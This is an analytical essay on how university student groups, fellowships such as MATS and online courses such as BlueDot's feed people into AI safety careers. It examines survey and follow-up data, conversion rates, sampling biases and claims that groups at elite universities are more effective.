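Rethink Priorities cannot tell how representative its respondents are, because nobody knows the true make-up of the movement, and it suspects that less engaged people tend not to answer. Most importantly for AI safety, the 30.6 per cent figure measures how people got involved in effective altruism. Some of those people go on to change careers, but a respondent may also work as a dentist and give a tenth of her salary to charity.

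### Researchers in training

MATS pairs about 120 new AI safety researchers with about 100 mentors in each cohort. It has published a good deal of data, but almost all of it covers what happened to participants after they arrived. Otherwise it should be a better source, because its participants are entering the field and it selects them for research rather than for their ties to effective altruism.

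In 2024, 72 alumni answered a survey, 46 per cent of those from the first four programmes. Richards reports that 78 per cent were doing alignment research, either at an organisation or independently. A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. The most common ways they said the programme had helped were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). Neither set of published results includes how alumni first came to AI safety. MATS (2026) cautions that the 2025 survey was voluntary and over-represents engaged and successful alumni, so it would be an unreliable basis for estimating a group's share even if it had included the question.

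The MATS application form for summer 2026 asked applicants which kinds of AI safety courses, programmes and organisations they had already been involved with. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* covers 2,203 applicants, a far larger sample than either of Open Philanthropy's, but it uses only the number of categories each person ticked and has no figure for student groups. The follow-up questions would have been more informative, but a fault in the form swapped two sets of them, so people who reported a research programme were asked about courses, and people who reported a course were asked about research programmes. MATS regards those answers as unreliable for anyone who had not ticked both.

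The number of categories an applicant ticked barely predicted whether mentors would want them. MATS measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had ticked more categories than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not rank, with ties counting as half. The AUC was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. MATS suspects that the count is a noisy measure of commitment, because someone with one substantial involvement looks the same as, or worse than, someone with three superficial ones. The same problem would affect any survey that counted people as having been in a university group without asking whether they ran it or only attended a couple of times.

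One of MATS's directors has ranked the sources of applicants in a recruitment round held after Twitter became X in 2023. Personal recommendations came first, followed by posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, the online forum LessWrong, 80,000 Hours, and AI safety student groups. The ranking does not include percentages, but the student groups' sixth place suggests that most applicants did not come directly from one.

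MATS's question was also narrow, because it covered only where people had heard about MATS. A student who joined a reading group in her first year and saw the fellowship advertised on X in her third would count under X, or under personal recommendation if a friend from the group told her about it.

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs online courses on AI safety, has the same difficulty with its data. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, breaks down where participants in one round of the alignment course had heard of it:

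- About 60 per cent of those accepted came on someone's recommendation. The effective altruism community "broadly" accounted for 20 per cent of all accepted participants, generic referrals for another 20, and 80,000 Hours for 15. MATS, three other organisations and the YouTuber Rob Miles together supplied the other 5.
- A further 8 per cent found the course through a search engine.

Jones's figures have no category for student groups. A participant whose group organiser had recommended the course could be in the "broadly" 20 per cent or the generic 20 per cent, so these participants can't be counted separately. ERA, which runs a summer research fellowship, likewise found that applicants most often heard of it through personal connections and effective altruism sources. University groups plausibly led to a fair number of these referrals, but any figure would be a guess.

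Employers' views are even less direct evidence. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI suggested how people could gain the skills to be hired. BlueDot's courses came up most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship, MATS, fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the ERA and Pivotal fellowships. No student group came up repeatedly. But the survey was meant to gather advice for job hunters, and suggesting a student group doesn't help those who have already left university. An employer could believe both that student groups introduce many people to AI safety and that MATS is the best next step.

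Older surveys of aspiring researchers mostly asked about obstacles. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes one from early 2021 in which AI Safety Support, a nonprofit, asked people what information they were missing, what would help them and why they weren't working on AI safety. One of its organisers later estimated, from the timing of the replies, that half the respondents came from Rob Miles's YouTube audience. If the survey had asked how people discovered AI safety, YouTube would have been the most common answer. The same sampling bias occurs, less visibly, whenever a programme, website or funder surveys the people it already knows how to reach.

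### Has the way in changed?

Bergal thinks that before 2023, many more of the people now doing valuable AI safety work came to it through effective altruism, whereas it is now more common to encounter AI safety first. This is her impression, though an informed one, since her team funds most of the programmes involved. No published survey has used the same question both before and after 2023.

In Rethink Priorities' earlier surveys, about 60 per cent of longtermists had previously prioritised a different cause. An effective altruism group could therefore use a talk on global poverty to recruit a future AI safety researcher, who would change cause later. A student who now hears about AI risk in the news and joins an AI safety club does not go through that change.

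AI safety groups also appear to have taken over part of the recruiting. In 2023 MATS directed more of its advertising at AI safety student groups because they had recently grown. When its director later ranked the sources of applicants, the list included AI safety student groups but not effective altruism groups. This is consistent with Bergal's account, but effective altruism groups may still have mattered, because their members could have reached MATS through LessWrong, 80,000 Hours or a friend. In BlueDot's 2024 figures, a year after Bergal's turning point, 20 per cent of participants still came from the effective altruism community.

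Training programmes offer little evidence of a shift towards routes outside universities. The share of students at MATS seems to have risen, from 30 per cent of the summer 2023 cohort, according to MATS's report on that programme, to about half of accepted participants, by the director's later estimate. However, only about a fifth of participants in recent cohorts were undergraduates. BlueDot gave undergraduates lower priority after its March 2024 course, but it chose to favour doctoral students as well as professionals. Jones found that undergraduates attended an average of 5.9 sessions, compared with 7.6 for professionals, and made a disproportionate number of requests to switch sessions.

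These figures describe people's situation when they entered a programme. MATS would record a 28-year-old software engineer as a professional even if he had spent three years in a university group. The fellowship would have to ask about his past to distinguish him from a colleague who first read about AI safety at work.

University groups could be supplying more people than before even if their share of new entrants has fallen, because the field has grown so much. MATS had 461 applicants in summer 2023 and about 2,200 in summer 2026. Suppose that 20 per cent of the 2023 applicants and 10 per cent of the 2026 applicants came from university groups. The share would have halved, but the number of people would have risen from about 92 to 220. Surveys that report only percentages therefore cannot show whether a group's share fell because it supplied fewer people or because the field grew.

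Questionnaires also make the boundary between groups and their competitors look clearer than it is. Bergal notes that full-time Stanford students started MATS alongside their studies. BlueDot's alignment course grew out of a 168-participant online seminar that Effective Altruism Cambridge ran with collaborators in the summer of 2021. A professional who joins either programme today without ever having been in a student group will credit MATS or BlueDot in a survey and not mention the students who built it.

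## What groups record about their own members

Surveys of professionals ask people who reached the field how they got there. A group can instead take everyone who joined in a given year, including those who soon lost interest, and find out what they do now. Organisers usually have the application forms they would need to start, but very few have published such a count. Most report how many people attended. Those who mention careers tend to give a total without explaining who it includes.

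### Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech's organisers have published more numbers than most. In spring 2022, when the university's effective altruism group still ran its AI safety activities, 33 people took a technical reading course, and about 15 of them (45 per cent) then planned to work in AI safety. The organisers didn't report in their two later retrospectives whether those 15 people got jobs in the field.

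By 2024–25 a separate AI safety group was receiving over 160 applications a year and running its course for 16 cohorts of six to eight fellows, or 96 to 128 places. The organisers described the course as having high recall and low precision. More than 90 per cent of organisers and engaged members had once been fellows, but the organisers estimated that fewer than 20 per cent of these fellows, or about 25 people at most, became engaged members, a term they did not define.

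Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reports that at least 15 members took up paid fellowships or full-time roles in 2025–26. Some went to research fellowships such as MATS, Astra and Pivotal, and others to employers including Meta's alignment team and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The organisers don't say how many took short fellowships and how many took jobs. They call 2025–26 an outlier year and give no comparable total for an ordinary one.

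### One group, four conversion rates

Over the two semesters of 2025–26 the group received 359 applications, 238 for its technical course and 121 for its policy course. It accepted about 126 and 43 people respectively, or 169 in all. Technical cohorts shrank to roughly half their starting size by the end, and policy cohorts to about 85 per cent, so

people still attending at the end ≈ (0.50 × 126) + (0.85 × 43) ≈ 63 + 37 = 100

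The group puts its active membership at 50 to 100. Dividing the same 15 placements by each number gives very different results:

| Denominator | People | 15 placements as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 359 | 4% |
| Accepted onto a course | 169 | 9% |
| Still attending at the end | about 100 | 15% |
| Active members | 50–100 | 15–30% |

An organiser could truthfully quote any of these figures. The 9 per cent is the fairest measure of the course, because people who already meant to enter the field are more likely to stay to the end, and dividing by finishers leaves out the students whom the course failed to interest.

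A group can also raise its rate by being more selective, even if no more of its members enter the field. If Georgia Tech had accepted only its 60 keenest applicants, and they had included all 15 who entered the field, the rate would have been 25 per cent.

Even the 9 per cent mixes different people, because some of the 15 must have joined before 2025. One of them seems to be an organiser who helped write the previous year's report, then did the Astra fellowship and became METR's chief of staff. Of the 169 people accepted, 70 were undergraduates, many of them years away from a first job, and another 27 were not students at all. Calculating a proper rate would require following only the 169 for several years, and the result could be higher or lower than 9 per cent.

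### British Columbia

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes the first year of the club that Lucy and Josh founded at the University of British Columbia in 2024. They had hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety. About 50 people took part in their programmes, and over 150 joined the group's Slack. The founders know of about seven former participants who now work in the field.

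Seven out of 50 is 14 per cent, higher than Georgia Tech's 9 per cent in its outlier year. Josh was still disappointed. He had started the group partly on the theory that students think so little about their careers that a strong argument about AI risk would redirect many of them, and he didn't see that happening.

Josh had data from the first and last sessions of the autumn technical course, where participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The mean rose from 3.41 (22 answers) to 3.69 (16 answers), and the median stayed at 3.5. He concluded that the course had at most a modest effect on people's plans.

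The survey can't really support that conclusion, or the opposite one. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match a person's first rating to their last, and six fewer people answered the second time. The first 22 ratings add up to 75 and the last 16 to 59. If the six missing people had rated themselves about 2.7 on average, their absence alone would account for the whole rise:

(75 − 59) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.7

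In that case, nobody may have changed their mind. But suppose instead that the same 16 people answered both times, with a mean near 3.4, and that two of them moved from 3 to 5 while everyone else gave the same answer. The mean would rise by 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, almost exactly what Josh saw. Two changed careers out of 16 would be an excellent result for a reading course. An average is a poor way to detect a large change in a few people, which is the kind of effect organisers hope for.

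The count of seven has the opposite weakness, because it includes people who entered the field whatever their reasons. Lucy once mentioned forecasts about advanced AI to a man at a dance class who turned out to already know about AI safety and have relevant research experience. He came to the group's events, and MATS and Anthropic, the AI company, later accepted him for fellowships. The founders don't say whether he is one of the seven. They guess that the group helped cause at least some of the seven decisions, and they admit in a footnote that they never settled what counts as working on AI safety.

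Josh gives several reasons for the gap between interest and action. Paid positions are scarce and competitive, and some students have family or money worries that rule out an uncertain career. The university had no professors focused on AI safety, and the city had no significant employer in the field. He also thinks people often need months or years to absorb the arguments. The group's attempts to get participants doing projects went badly. A small hackathon drew two people, though the organisers had scheduled it for the week before final exams.

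### Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge

None of the AI safety groups at these six universities appears to have published how many of its former members now work in the field. The groups have published other figures, some of which sound like career outcomes.

Harvard's group started in early 2022. Three months later, *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, written by one of its founders, reported more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. But the founder had invited students already known to be interested, and had used "considering career in alignment" as the criterion for admission, which more or less guaranteed this result.

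That autumn the Harvard and MIT groups ran a joint introductory course. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, it drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, of whom about 60 (46 per cent) were still attending near the end of the semester. That share is close to the figure for Georgia Tech's technical course, and more people dropped out at MIT than at Harvard. The two groups also held retreats for 85 people in total. The organisers considered these unusually effective because several participants at each said they had become much more likely to pursue a career in the field. The organisers did not say exactly how many, and apparently never reported whether those people pursued one. By March 2023, The Harvard Crimson counted 35 members from the two universities, plus roughly 50 students on the course.

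Both groups have since switched to counting papers. The Harvard group, now called AISST, credits its members with more than 24 technical papers and governance works in the summer of 2024. Several undergraduates were lead authors, but the members counted also include a researcher already employed at Anthropic, several doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher. AISST describes about 25 works, so the total seems to include the postdoc's three papers on medical imaging. It acknowledges that many members arrive "equipped to contribute". MAIA, the MIT group, advertises 43 papers by members and alumni, and Georgia Tech reports 13 conference papers by its group's members over two years. A paper is easier to verify than a career change, but a group that attracts established researchers will have many publications even if it never changes anyone's plans.

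At Stanford, the effective altruism group has the nearest thing to a career count. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, its lead organiser from 2019 to 2021 estimates that the group took about ten people from knowing little about effective altruism to being "super dedicated" to careers guided by it, and helped five or more who were already committed. Most groups are less careful to separate the two. The organiser doesn't say how many students took part, though, and "dedicated" describes an attitude that could have led to work on animal welfare as easily as on AI. The organiser was also putting in about 40 hours a week, which few student volunteers can match. Stanford's separate AI safety group, founded in 2022, published its plans for the following year in *The Tree of Life*, but apparently no account of what its members went on to do.

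Open Philanthropy recommended a $227,000 grant to Berkeley's group, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy advises. In spring 2023 the group brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants for a research programme that later grew into SPAR. Public accounts give the number of participants but not their later careers.

Oxford's organisers set a goal well suited to a count of members' careers. They wrote in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* that they wanted to increase the number and quality of technical people pursuing AI safety research. They later withdrew the detailed document behind the post and said they no longer endorsed parts of it, including that objective. Their successors introduce themselves individually in OAISI's *Current members*. A co-founder was on leave from his degree to work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and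 a first-year undergraduate on the committee had already done contract work for METR.

CAISH, Cambridge's AI safety group, tells applicants in *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* that its alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. This list of employers doesn't show how many alumni work there.

### A course that looked everyone up

The fullest public follow-up covers an online course that two staff members of Effective Altruism Cambridge ran. The course received 450 applications in 2022 and accepted 342 people.

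BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course*, published in June 2024, follows up on the 342 people accepted onto the course. Two years later, the team searched for each of them online, sent them a survey, and compared the results with their original application forms. When they were accepted, 18 (5 per cent) were working on AI safety. By 2024, 123 (36 per cent) were doing so more or less full-time.

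This is much better than counting the successes that organisers happen to remember, because it has a fixed list of people, a starting point and a stated threshold. The final total can still be misleading. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had written on their application forms that they wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea how. The other 20 had planned a different career or none, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. Of everyone accepted, 36 per cent are now in the field, 31 per cent entered it after the course, and at most 6 per cent entered it after the course having shown no earlier interest.

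BlueDot did not systematically track attendance in 2022, so someone who accepted a place, never turned up and later joined an AI company would still count as a success. Attendance records would have let the team check whether people who finished the course did better than people who dropped out in the first week, although keener people would be more likely to finish anyway.

Most people who applied to an online alignment course in 2022 had already discovered the subject, so a club that recruits at a freshers' fair probably won't reach 36 per cent.

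### Who is missing from the records

Organisers hear about members who succeed. A student who wins a fellowship is likely to tell the people who wrote the reference, while one who becomes an accountant has no reason to get in touch. When organisers later list placements from memory, they leave out the accountant, and often don't count them in the total number of members either.

A commenter on *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA* found that most members of university effective altruism clubs drift away into careers with fairly little impact. Rethink Priorities' *Local EA Group Organizers Survey 2019* found that 14,392 people had some contact with local groups of all kinds that year. Organisers considered 1,498 of them, about 10 per cent, highly engaged. Nobody followed the other 90 per cent, some of whom may have ended up in relevant work years later without telling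 anyone.

It is also unclear what organisers mean by a "placement", since many of the best-known destinations are fellowships that last a few months. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traces over 600 current participants and alumni of nine such programmes, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal. In its preliminary results, about 80 per cent of alumni were still working in AI safety. If all 15 of Georgia Tech's placements had been fellowships of this kind, then at that rate about 12 of those people would still be in the field at a similar follow-up. Over 10 per cent of fellows went on to another fellowship, so a group that adds up placements year by year would count some people twice.

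One of Oxford's committee members could appear in the records of three programmes. He discovered AI safety through the effective altruism community at Cambridge, did an ERA fellowship, and then moved to Oxford, where he helps run introductory programmes.

Counting founders can inflate these totals, as it may have done in the 2020 survey. The student who set up an AI policy group at George Washington University, and wrote about it in *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, had already completed BlueDot's governance course and spent a summer at an AI safety nonprofit. Similarly, Georgia Tech's organisers say that almost all the members who completed competitive fellowships, or who seem likely to stay in the field, had expressed interest in AI safety early on. This could mean that the course quickly persuades the right people, or that they were already interested when they joined.

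To choose between those explanations, an organiser would need to know what happened to similar people who did not join. No group has published such a comparison, even though selective groups already have the names of the people they turned down. Georgia Tech turned down about 190 applications in 2025–26, and its organisers say they missed several great applicants in the autumn only because they lacked room. Someone could look up those applicants in 2028 and compare them with the people who got places. The organisers' selection would bias the comparison, but it would still be better than having none.

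The published records also come from an unusual set of groups, because organisers rarely write retrospectives on groups with few regular members and no placements. *Growth and engagement in EA groups*, a 2022 census, found that a small share of effective altruism groups produced most of the outcomes it measured. Groups had 12 engaged members on average, but the median was six.

### The objection that almost nobody gets a job

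In early 2022, when many effective altruism organisers were thinking of turning their groups towards AI safety, one student organiser argued against it. The organiser wrote that it is hard to sustain a community around a cause in which fewer than 1 per cent of members will be able to get jobs, and that most of the effort spent on the other 99 per cent would be wasted. The organiser recommended that those who cared about AI safety leave their groups and build a recruitment pipeline for the few people who could do the work.

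The 1 per cent came from recent hiring rounds for technical researchers at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, where about 100 people had applied for each place. That is a rate per application at two employers. It would be the same as a rate per person only if everyone applied once. If each job attracts 100 applications and each candidate applies for ten jobs, then

jobs per candidate = 10 ÷ 100 = 10 per cent

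An organiser from Georgia Tech's effective altruism group replied differently, arguing that the two employers received many applications from unqualified people because they had listed hardly any firm requirements. The organiser added that AI jobs in general are also hard to get, yet general AI clubs thrive on many campuses. But the organiser agreed that an effective altruism club should not tell all its members to aim for AI safety jobs.

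The later records mostly contradict the 1 per cent figure. Georgia Tech's 15 placements equal 4 per cent of even its applications, and they would be less than 1 per cent of members only if the group had more than 1,500. British Columbia's seven placements equal 14 per cent of participants and about 5 per cent of everyone on its Slack. The 1 per cent figure is somewhat more plausible if "jobs" means only permanent posts. If only three of Georgia Tech's 15 placements were permanent, the rate would be 0.8 per cent of applications, though still nearly 2 per cent of people accepted.

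The complaint about wasted effort doesn't depend on the exact percentage, and organisers now partly accept it. The Georgia Tech group now advises other groups to spend most of their time on a few highly motivated people. It dropped a self-study programme in technical skills after finding that only two of about 40 participants still worked with the group. At a workshop for AI safety organisers, participants voted five to two in favour of starting people on something shorter than the usual introductory course, to spend less effort on those who won't continue.

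Organisers have kept the broad intake because they doubt they can pick the right people in advance. In *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive*, McCurdy and Woodside compared the scores Yale's organisers gave applicants with how engaged those people later became, and found no correlation. Some who had barely got in became extremely involved. As commenters pointed out, the comparison covers only people whom Yale accepted, which can hide a real relationship. Height, for example, is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, because the short candidates never made the team. Still, if organisers can't tell in September which of 169 people will be among the 15, they have to teach all 169 to find them.

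The objector's stronger point was that clubs could send interested students to a central online course and save themselves the work of teaching. BlueDot's 2022 course took two people two weeks to select participants and one person three months to run, or roughly 700 hours for 342 people, not counting discussion leaders. At Harvard and MIT that autumn, more than a dozen organisers each worked over ten hours a week for about three months, or at least 1,500 hours in total, for a course of 130. That is about six times as many hours per participant, but the comparison is unfair to the Harvard and MIT organisers because their hours also included opening an office and running two retreats.

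Organisers reply that people engage more in person, but the attendance figures don't clearly support this. In the 2021 online seminar that developed into BlueDot's course, about 71 per cent of participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, whereas at Harvard and MIT fewer than half stayed for the whole semester. But the online participants had sought out a course on AI safety. About 30 of the 33 people on Georgia Tech's 2022 course had no previous contact with the effective altruism group that ran it, and many had come across a mailing-list message or the offer of a free book. A club's extra hours are worthwhile if enough of its members would never have applied to the online course.

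## Whether groups at selective universities achieve more than others

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44 to 53 per cent of the credit that respondents gave to groups. Supporters of elite campuses have often relied on this figure. For example, CEA's *A huge opportunity for impact*, which advertised full-time jobs running groups at top universities, cited it as a reason to work there. But receiving more credit is not the same as achieving more, and "achieving more" can mean several things.

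### More careers per what?

The claim could be about any of four rates:

- **Careers per group.** The survey bears on this one most directly. Respondents mentioned four groups at Harvard alone, so the four universities had at least seven, which averaged at most 6 per cent of the unweighted credit each. The other 59 or so averaged about 1 per cent. Many more groups got nothing, since Rethink Priorities' *EA groups survey 2020* heard from 222 around the world.
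- **Careers per member.** Open Philanthropy did not count members, so the survey can't address this. CEA hopes that groups at ten top universities will each have 50 students a year finishing an introductory fellowship and eight taking significant action, or 16 per cent. The British Columbia group's founders know of alumni in the field equal to 14 per cent of their participants. The two figures count different things, but they give no hint of a large gap.
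- **Careers per dollar.** The survey has no spending data either. According to Rethink Priorities, the median group in 2020 ran on an estimated 20 organiser-hours a month. One full-time organiser works about 160, so a group with one would need eight times as many careers to do equally well per hour.
- **Careers per year of existence.** This requires founding dates, and Open Philanthropy did not adjust its figures for them.

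The survey supports the first claim, if credit is a fair guide to careers, but provides almost no evidence on the other three. A funder deciding where to put the next grant mostly needs to know whether the third is true.

### Where the respondents had studied

Of the 217 respondents, 61 per cent had studied at one of the 15 top-ranked universities on Rose's list, as undergraduates or graduate students, and 44 per cent had been undergraduates at one. Weighting respondents by the expected value of their careers hardly changed either figure.

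Rose puts the equivalent undergraduate share in the 2019 survey of the wider effective altruism movement at about 15 per cent, roughly a third of the share in Open Philanthropy's sample. Graduates of these universities may be more likely to have the careers the funder was looking for, or its advisers may have mostly known people who had studied at such places. Either way, groups at those 15 universities had an advantage in receiving credit.

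To see how big a head start, suppose that all university groups are equally good. Every respondent who studied somewhere with a group gives it the same credit on average, wherever it was. If every university had a group, the top 15 would be expected to receive

61 ÷ (61 + 39) = 61 per cent of the credit given to university groups.

They received 56 ÷ 64 = 88 per cent of it unweighted, and 61 ÷ 76 = 80 per cent weighted. So the respondents' backgrounds account for much, but not all, of the concentration.

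However, plenty of universities had no group in the mid-2010s, and a respondent can't credit a group that didn't exist. Assume that all of the top 15 had one, but that only 40 per cent of the other respondents had studied somewhere that did. (Nobody has published the real number.) Then the expected share becomes

61 ÷ (61 + 0.40 × 39) = 61 ÷ 76.6 = 80 per cent,

which is the weighted result, with no difference in quality between groups. Matching the unweighted result would require a lower figure, about 22 per cent.

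At the other extreme, if every respondent had a group available, those from the top 15 gave university groups 2.6 times as much credit per person as everyone else in the weighted figures, and 4.5 times as much in the unweighted ones. The data are consistent with anything from no advantage to a fairly large one, depending on how many respondents had a group available, which Open Philanthropy could probably work out from its own files.

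The equal-groups theory is less plausible if groups mainly influence undergraduates. The starting share is then 44 per cent instead of 61. For the theory to hold, only about 19 per cent of the other respondents (11 per cent using the unweighted figures) could have had a group available, which is possible but unlikely.

### Four universities against eleven

The same method can compare the four famous universities with the other eleven on the list, although it takes more guesswork. About 8 per cent of respondents had been undergraduates at Oxford and another 8 per cent at Cambridge. Rose says that Harvard and Stanford supplied respondents at a similar rate for their size. If each has about 7,000 undergraduates, compared with 12,000 at Oxford or Cambridge, that comes to

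8 × (7,000 ÷ 12,000) ≈ 4.7 per cent of respondents each.

The four together then had about 25 per cent of respondents as undergraduates, leaving 19 per cent for the other eleven. Their groups had 44 and 12 points of the unweighted credit respectively, so

(44 ÷ 25) ÷ (12 ÷ 19) ≈ 2.8.

Groups at the four universities got nearly three times as much credit per former undergraduate as groups at the other eleven, or about five times as much using the weighted figures. Including graduate students would narrow the gap somewhat, because Oxford attracted a lot of them.

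Princeton, MIT and Yale are about as hard to get into as Harvard, so selectivity doesn't explain this gap. Several other factors could have put the four ahead.

### Age, neighbours and staff

The four universities' groups were much older than some of the others. Rose notes that some groups at top universities did not start until 2016 or later. Most of the influences in the survey date from 2015 to 2018, so a group active throughout had four years to influence respondents, while an equally good one that started at the beginning of 2017 had two. Age alone could produce a twofold difference, which is a large part of the threefold to fivefold gap. New groups also spend their first year or so recruiting members and learning how to operate.

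But an early start doesn't guarantee steady output. According to CEA, Stanford's group largely stopped operating in 2016 because its members graduated and moved away. For a few years it had one active member and didn't lead anyone new to become deeply involved. Its credit in the survey probably comes disproportionately from the years before and after that gap, which suggests that a few energetic organisers matter at least as much as the university's name.

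Location is harder to adjust for. Oxford housed the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, which employed many longtermists, and CEA had its offices alongside them. Rose thinks these institutes help explain why so many respondents had done graduate work at Oxford. Someone who moved there for a doctorate because of the institutes would already have been in the field, but might well credit the student group they then joined with helping them. Undergraduates in the group could also meet professional researchers over dinner, which even a well-run group could not offer in a city without such an institute. Stanford is similarly close to Open Philanthropy and several AI safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area.

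A good location may be a sound reason to fund a group, but the benefit comes from the surroundings. A funder who copied Oxford's reading course at another selective university would not also get Oxford's institutes.

A subtler problem is that the advisers who nominated respondents may have met many of the Oxford graduates they knew through the Oxford group, which would make the group's credit per former student too high. This seems quite likely, since people who recruit for longtermist organisations have good reason to visit the best-known groups. If the advisers only knew more Oxford graduates than Princeton graduates, the credit per former student would hardly change, because Oxford's share of respondents and its group's share of credit would rise by about the same proportion.

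Paid staff probably explain less of the 2020 results than they seem to. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford clearly had far more labour than the typical volunteer club by January 2022, when CEA surveyed their full-time organisers, but most of the influences in Open Philanthropy's survey came several years earlier. Staffing matters more if the later success of such groups is used to argue that elite campuses are special, because few other universities have been tested with a full-time organiser.

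### Princeton, MIT and Berkeley

Rose found the uneven credit among the top 15 hopeful. Groups at universities like Princeton and MIT had received little credit, so there might be room for much more impact there, or might have been in the past. This is a natural conclusion if students there are about as promising as Harvard's and only lacked a good group.

The survey's data on MIT complicate it. About 7 per cent of respondents had been undergraduates there, nearly as many as at Oxford, although MIT is much smaller:

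- MIT: 0.07 × 217 ≈ 15 respondents, or 3.4 per thousand current undergraduates
- Oxford: 0.08 × 217 ≈ 17 respondents, or 1.4 per thousand

Cambridge's rate is the same as Oxford's, and Yale's is similar to MIT's. MIT supplied people at more than twice Oxford's rate, although its student group earned little credit. This suggests that student groups are not the main reason some universities supply more people than others, because if they were, the universities with the most credited groups should have had the highest rates.

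Some of this is due to what students study. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with about 45 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2015, and MIT specialises in these subjects. The numbers are also small enough for a handful of people to change the result. Still, MIT students were evidently entering longtermist work by other routes. A better group might have brought in many more of them, as Rose hoped, or it might have spent much of its time on people who were coming anyway. The low credit given to the group shows that it had room to do more, but students might not have responded.

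Adding Berkeley, which narrowly missed the top 15, to the list would not change the basic pattern. The share of respondents who had studied at a listed university would rise from 61 to 66 per cent, and the listed universities' share of weighted group credit would rise similarly, from 61 to 65 per cent. But Berkeley alone accounts for more than a quarter of the weighted credit that went to university groups outside the list, so any estimate for "less selective" groups depends on a few of them.

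### What CEA's programmes measured

CEA is the organisation best placed to compare selective universities with others, because it has supported groups at both. It has twice run a special programme for groups at selective universities.

The Campus Specialist programme hired people for at least two years to build up groups at "focus universities". CEA had chosen these universities mainly for their record of producing influential graduates, and partly for the group's own record and the quality of its leaders. Their groups would therefore probably have looked better than others even if the extra help had no effect. CEA wanted at least a dozen campuses to each be helping eight or more people a year, by 2024, to start careers working on what it considered the world's most important problems. It estimated that top campuses were already producing around eight to ten such people, including those who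 would have done the same work without a group.

CEA gave no matching estimate for other universities. When people asked why it was concentrating on so few, CEA staff said they were analysing whether the focus programme or the broader one open to all universities produced more highly engaged people per full-time staff member. That would have been close to the comparison a funder needs, but CEA appears never to have published the result.

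The programme ended in 2022. CEA described this as a decision about its own focus and said it was just as excited about these universities as before. As evidence, it reported how useful organisers had found its help. Full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's activities 4.2 out of 7 on average, and support from other organisations 5.1. Organisers of younger groups at focus universities rated them 4.8 and 5.4 respectively. These ratings are a reasonable basis for deciding who should support organisers, but they don't measure whether the groups changed anyone's career.

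In 2024 CEA started again with the four famous universities plus Yale, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago and Pennsylvania. It kept the target of eight people a year from each, now to be reached by 2027, and named Stanford's group in 2020 and Cambridge's in 2021 as the standard to match or exceed. The earlier estimate of eight to ten therefore seems to describe one or two outstanding groups in a good year. If most elite campuses had already been producing that many, CEA would not have needed three more years to reach the target.

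The early results were again about activity. Organisers rated the programme 9.6 out of 10, slightly above the 9.1 that organisers gave CEA's standard mentoring scheme. Almost all the pilot groups had at least 20 sign-ups for their introductory fellowship, but CEA gave no sign-up figures for the hundreds of other groups it supports, so the two can't be compared.

### Choosing people within one university

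The case for selective universities assumes that admissions offices have already picked out people with unusual potential. Yale's effective altruism group tested whether its own further selection among these students worked. For several semesters it interviewed 22 to 40 applicants for its introductory fellowship, scored them from 1 to 5 in several categories, and admitted around 15.

McCurdy and Woodside later ranked the members of each cohort by how involved they had become. Serving as the group's president came top, followed by joining its executive team, and then by things like attending events regularly or mentoring. At the bottom was dropping out of the fellowship and never coming back. They compared these rankings with the interview scores using Spearman's rho, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The 95 per cent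 intervals come from their replies in the comments on *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive*:

| Cohort | Rho | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

Each interval is so wide that it is nearly useless by itself, and one commenter thought the group could have missed a strong positive relationship by bad luck. Pooling the cohorts makes that less likely. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a combined rho of about −0.04, with a range of −0.36 to 0.30. The scores may have been slightly useful, but they were probably not very good at ranking the people Yale admitted.

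How they would have done among the people Yale rejected is a separate question. The authors point out that they admitted most of the people they interviewed in the spring, so there were few rejected applicants, which reduces this concern for two of the four cohorts. They also knew of only about three rejected applicants who ever became involved, all of whom had reapplied and got in. The authors suspect both that the fellowship drew people in and that rejection put people off.

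*LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted* describes the same exercise at the London School of Economics group. Some individual scores predicted how people turned out, but not always in the direction the organisers expected. Applicants who scored well for open-mindedness and commitment went on to be less engaged. One reader suggested the questions might be measuring something else, such as willingness to give in to social pressure. The author thought a small sample was the most likely explanation, which is probably right.

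Neither study shows that selecting by university is pointless. The Yale study does not show how Yale students compare with students elsewhere, because only the summer 2020 cohort included people from outside Yale and the study does not report their results separately. It also measured involvement in a club, with the top ranks reserved for people who ran it, so a future researcher who did the reading and then spent their evenings in a laboratory would have ranked near the bottom.

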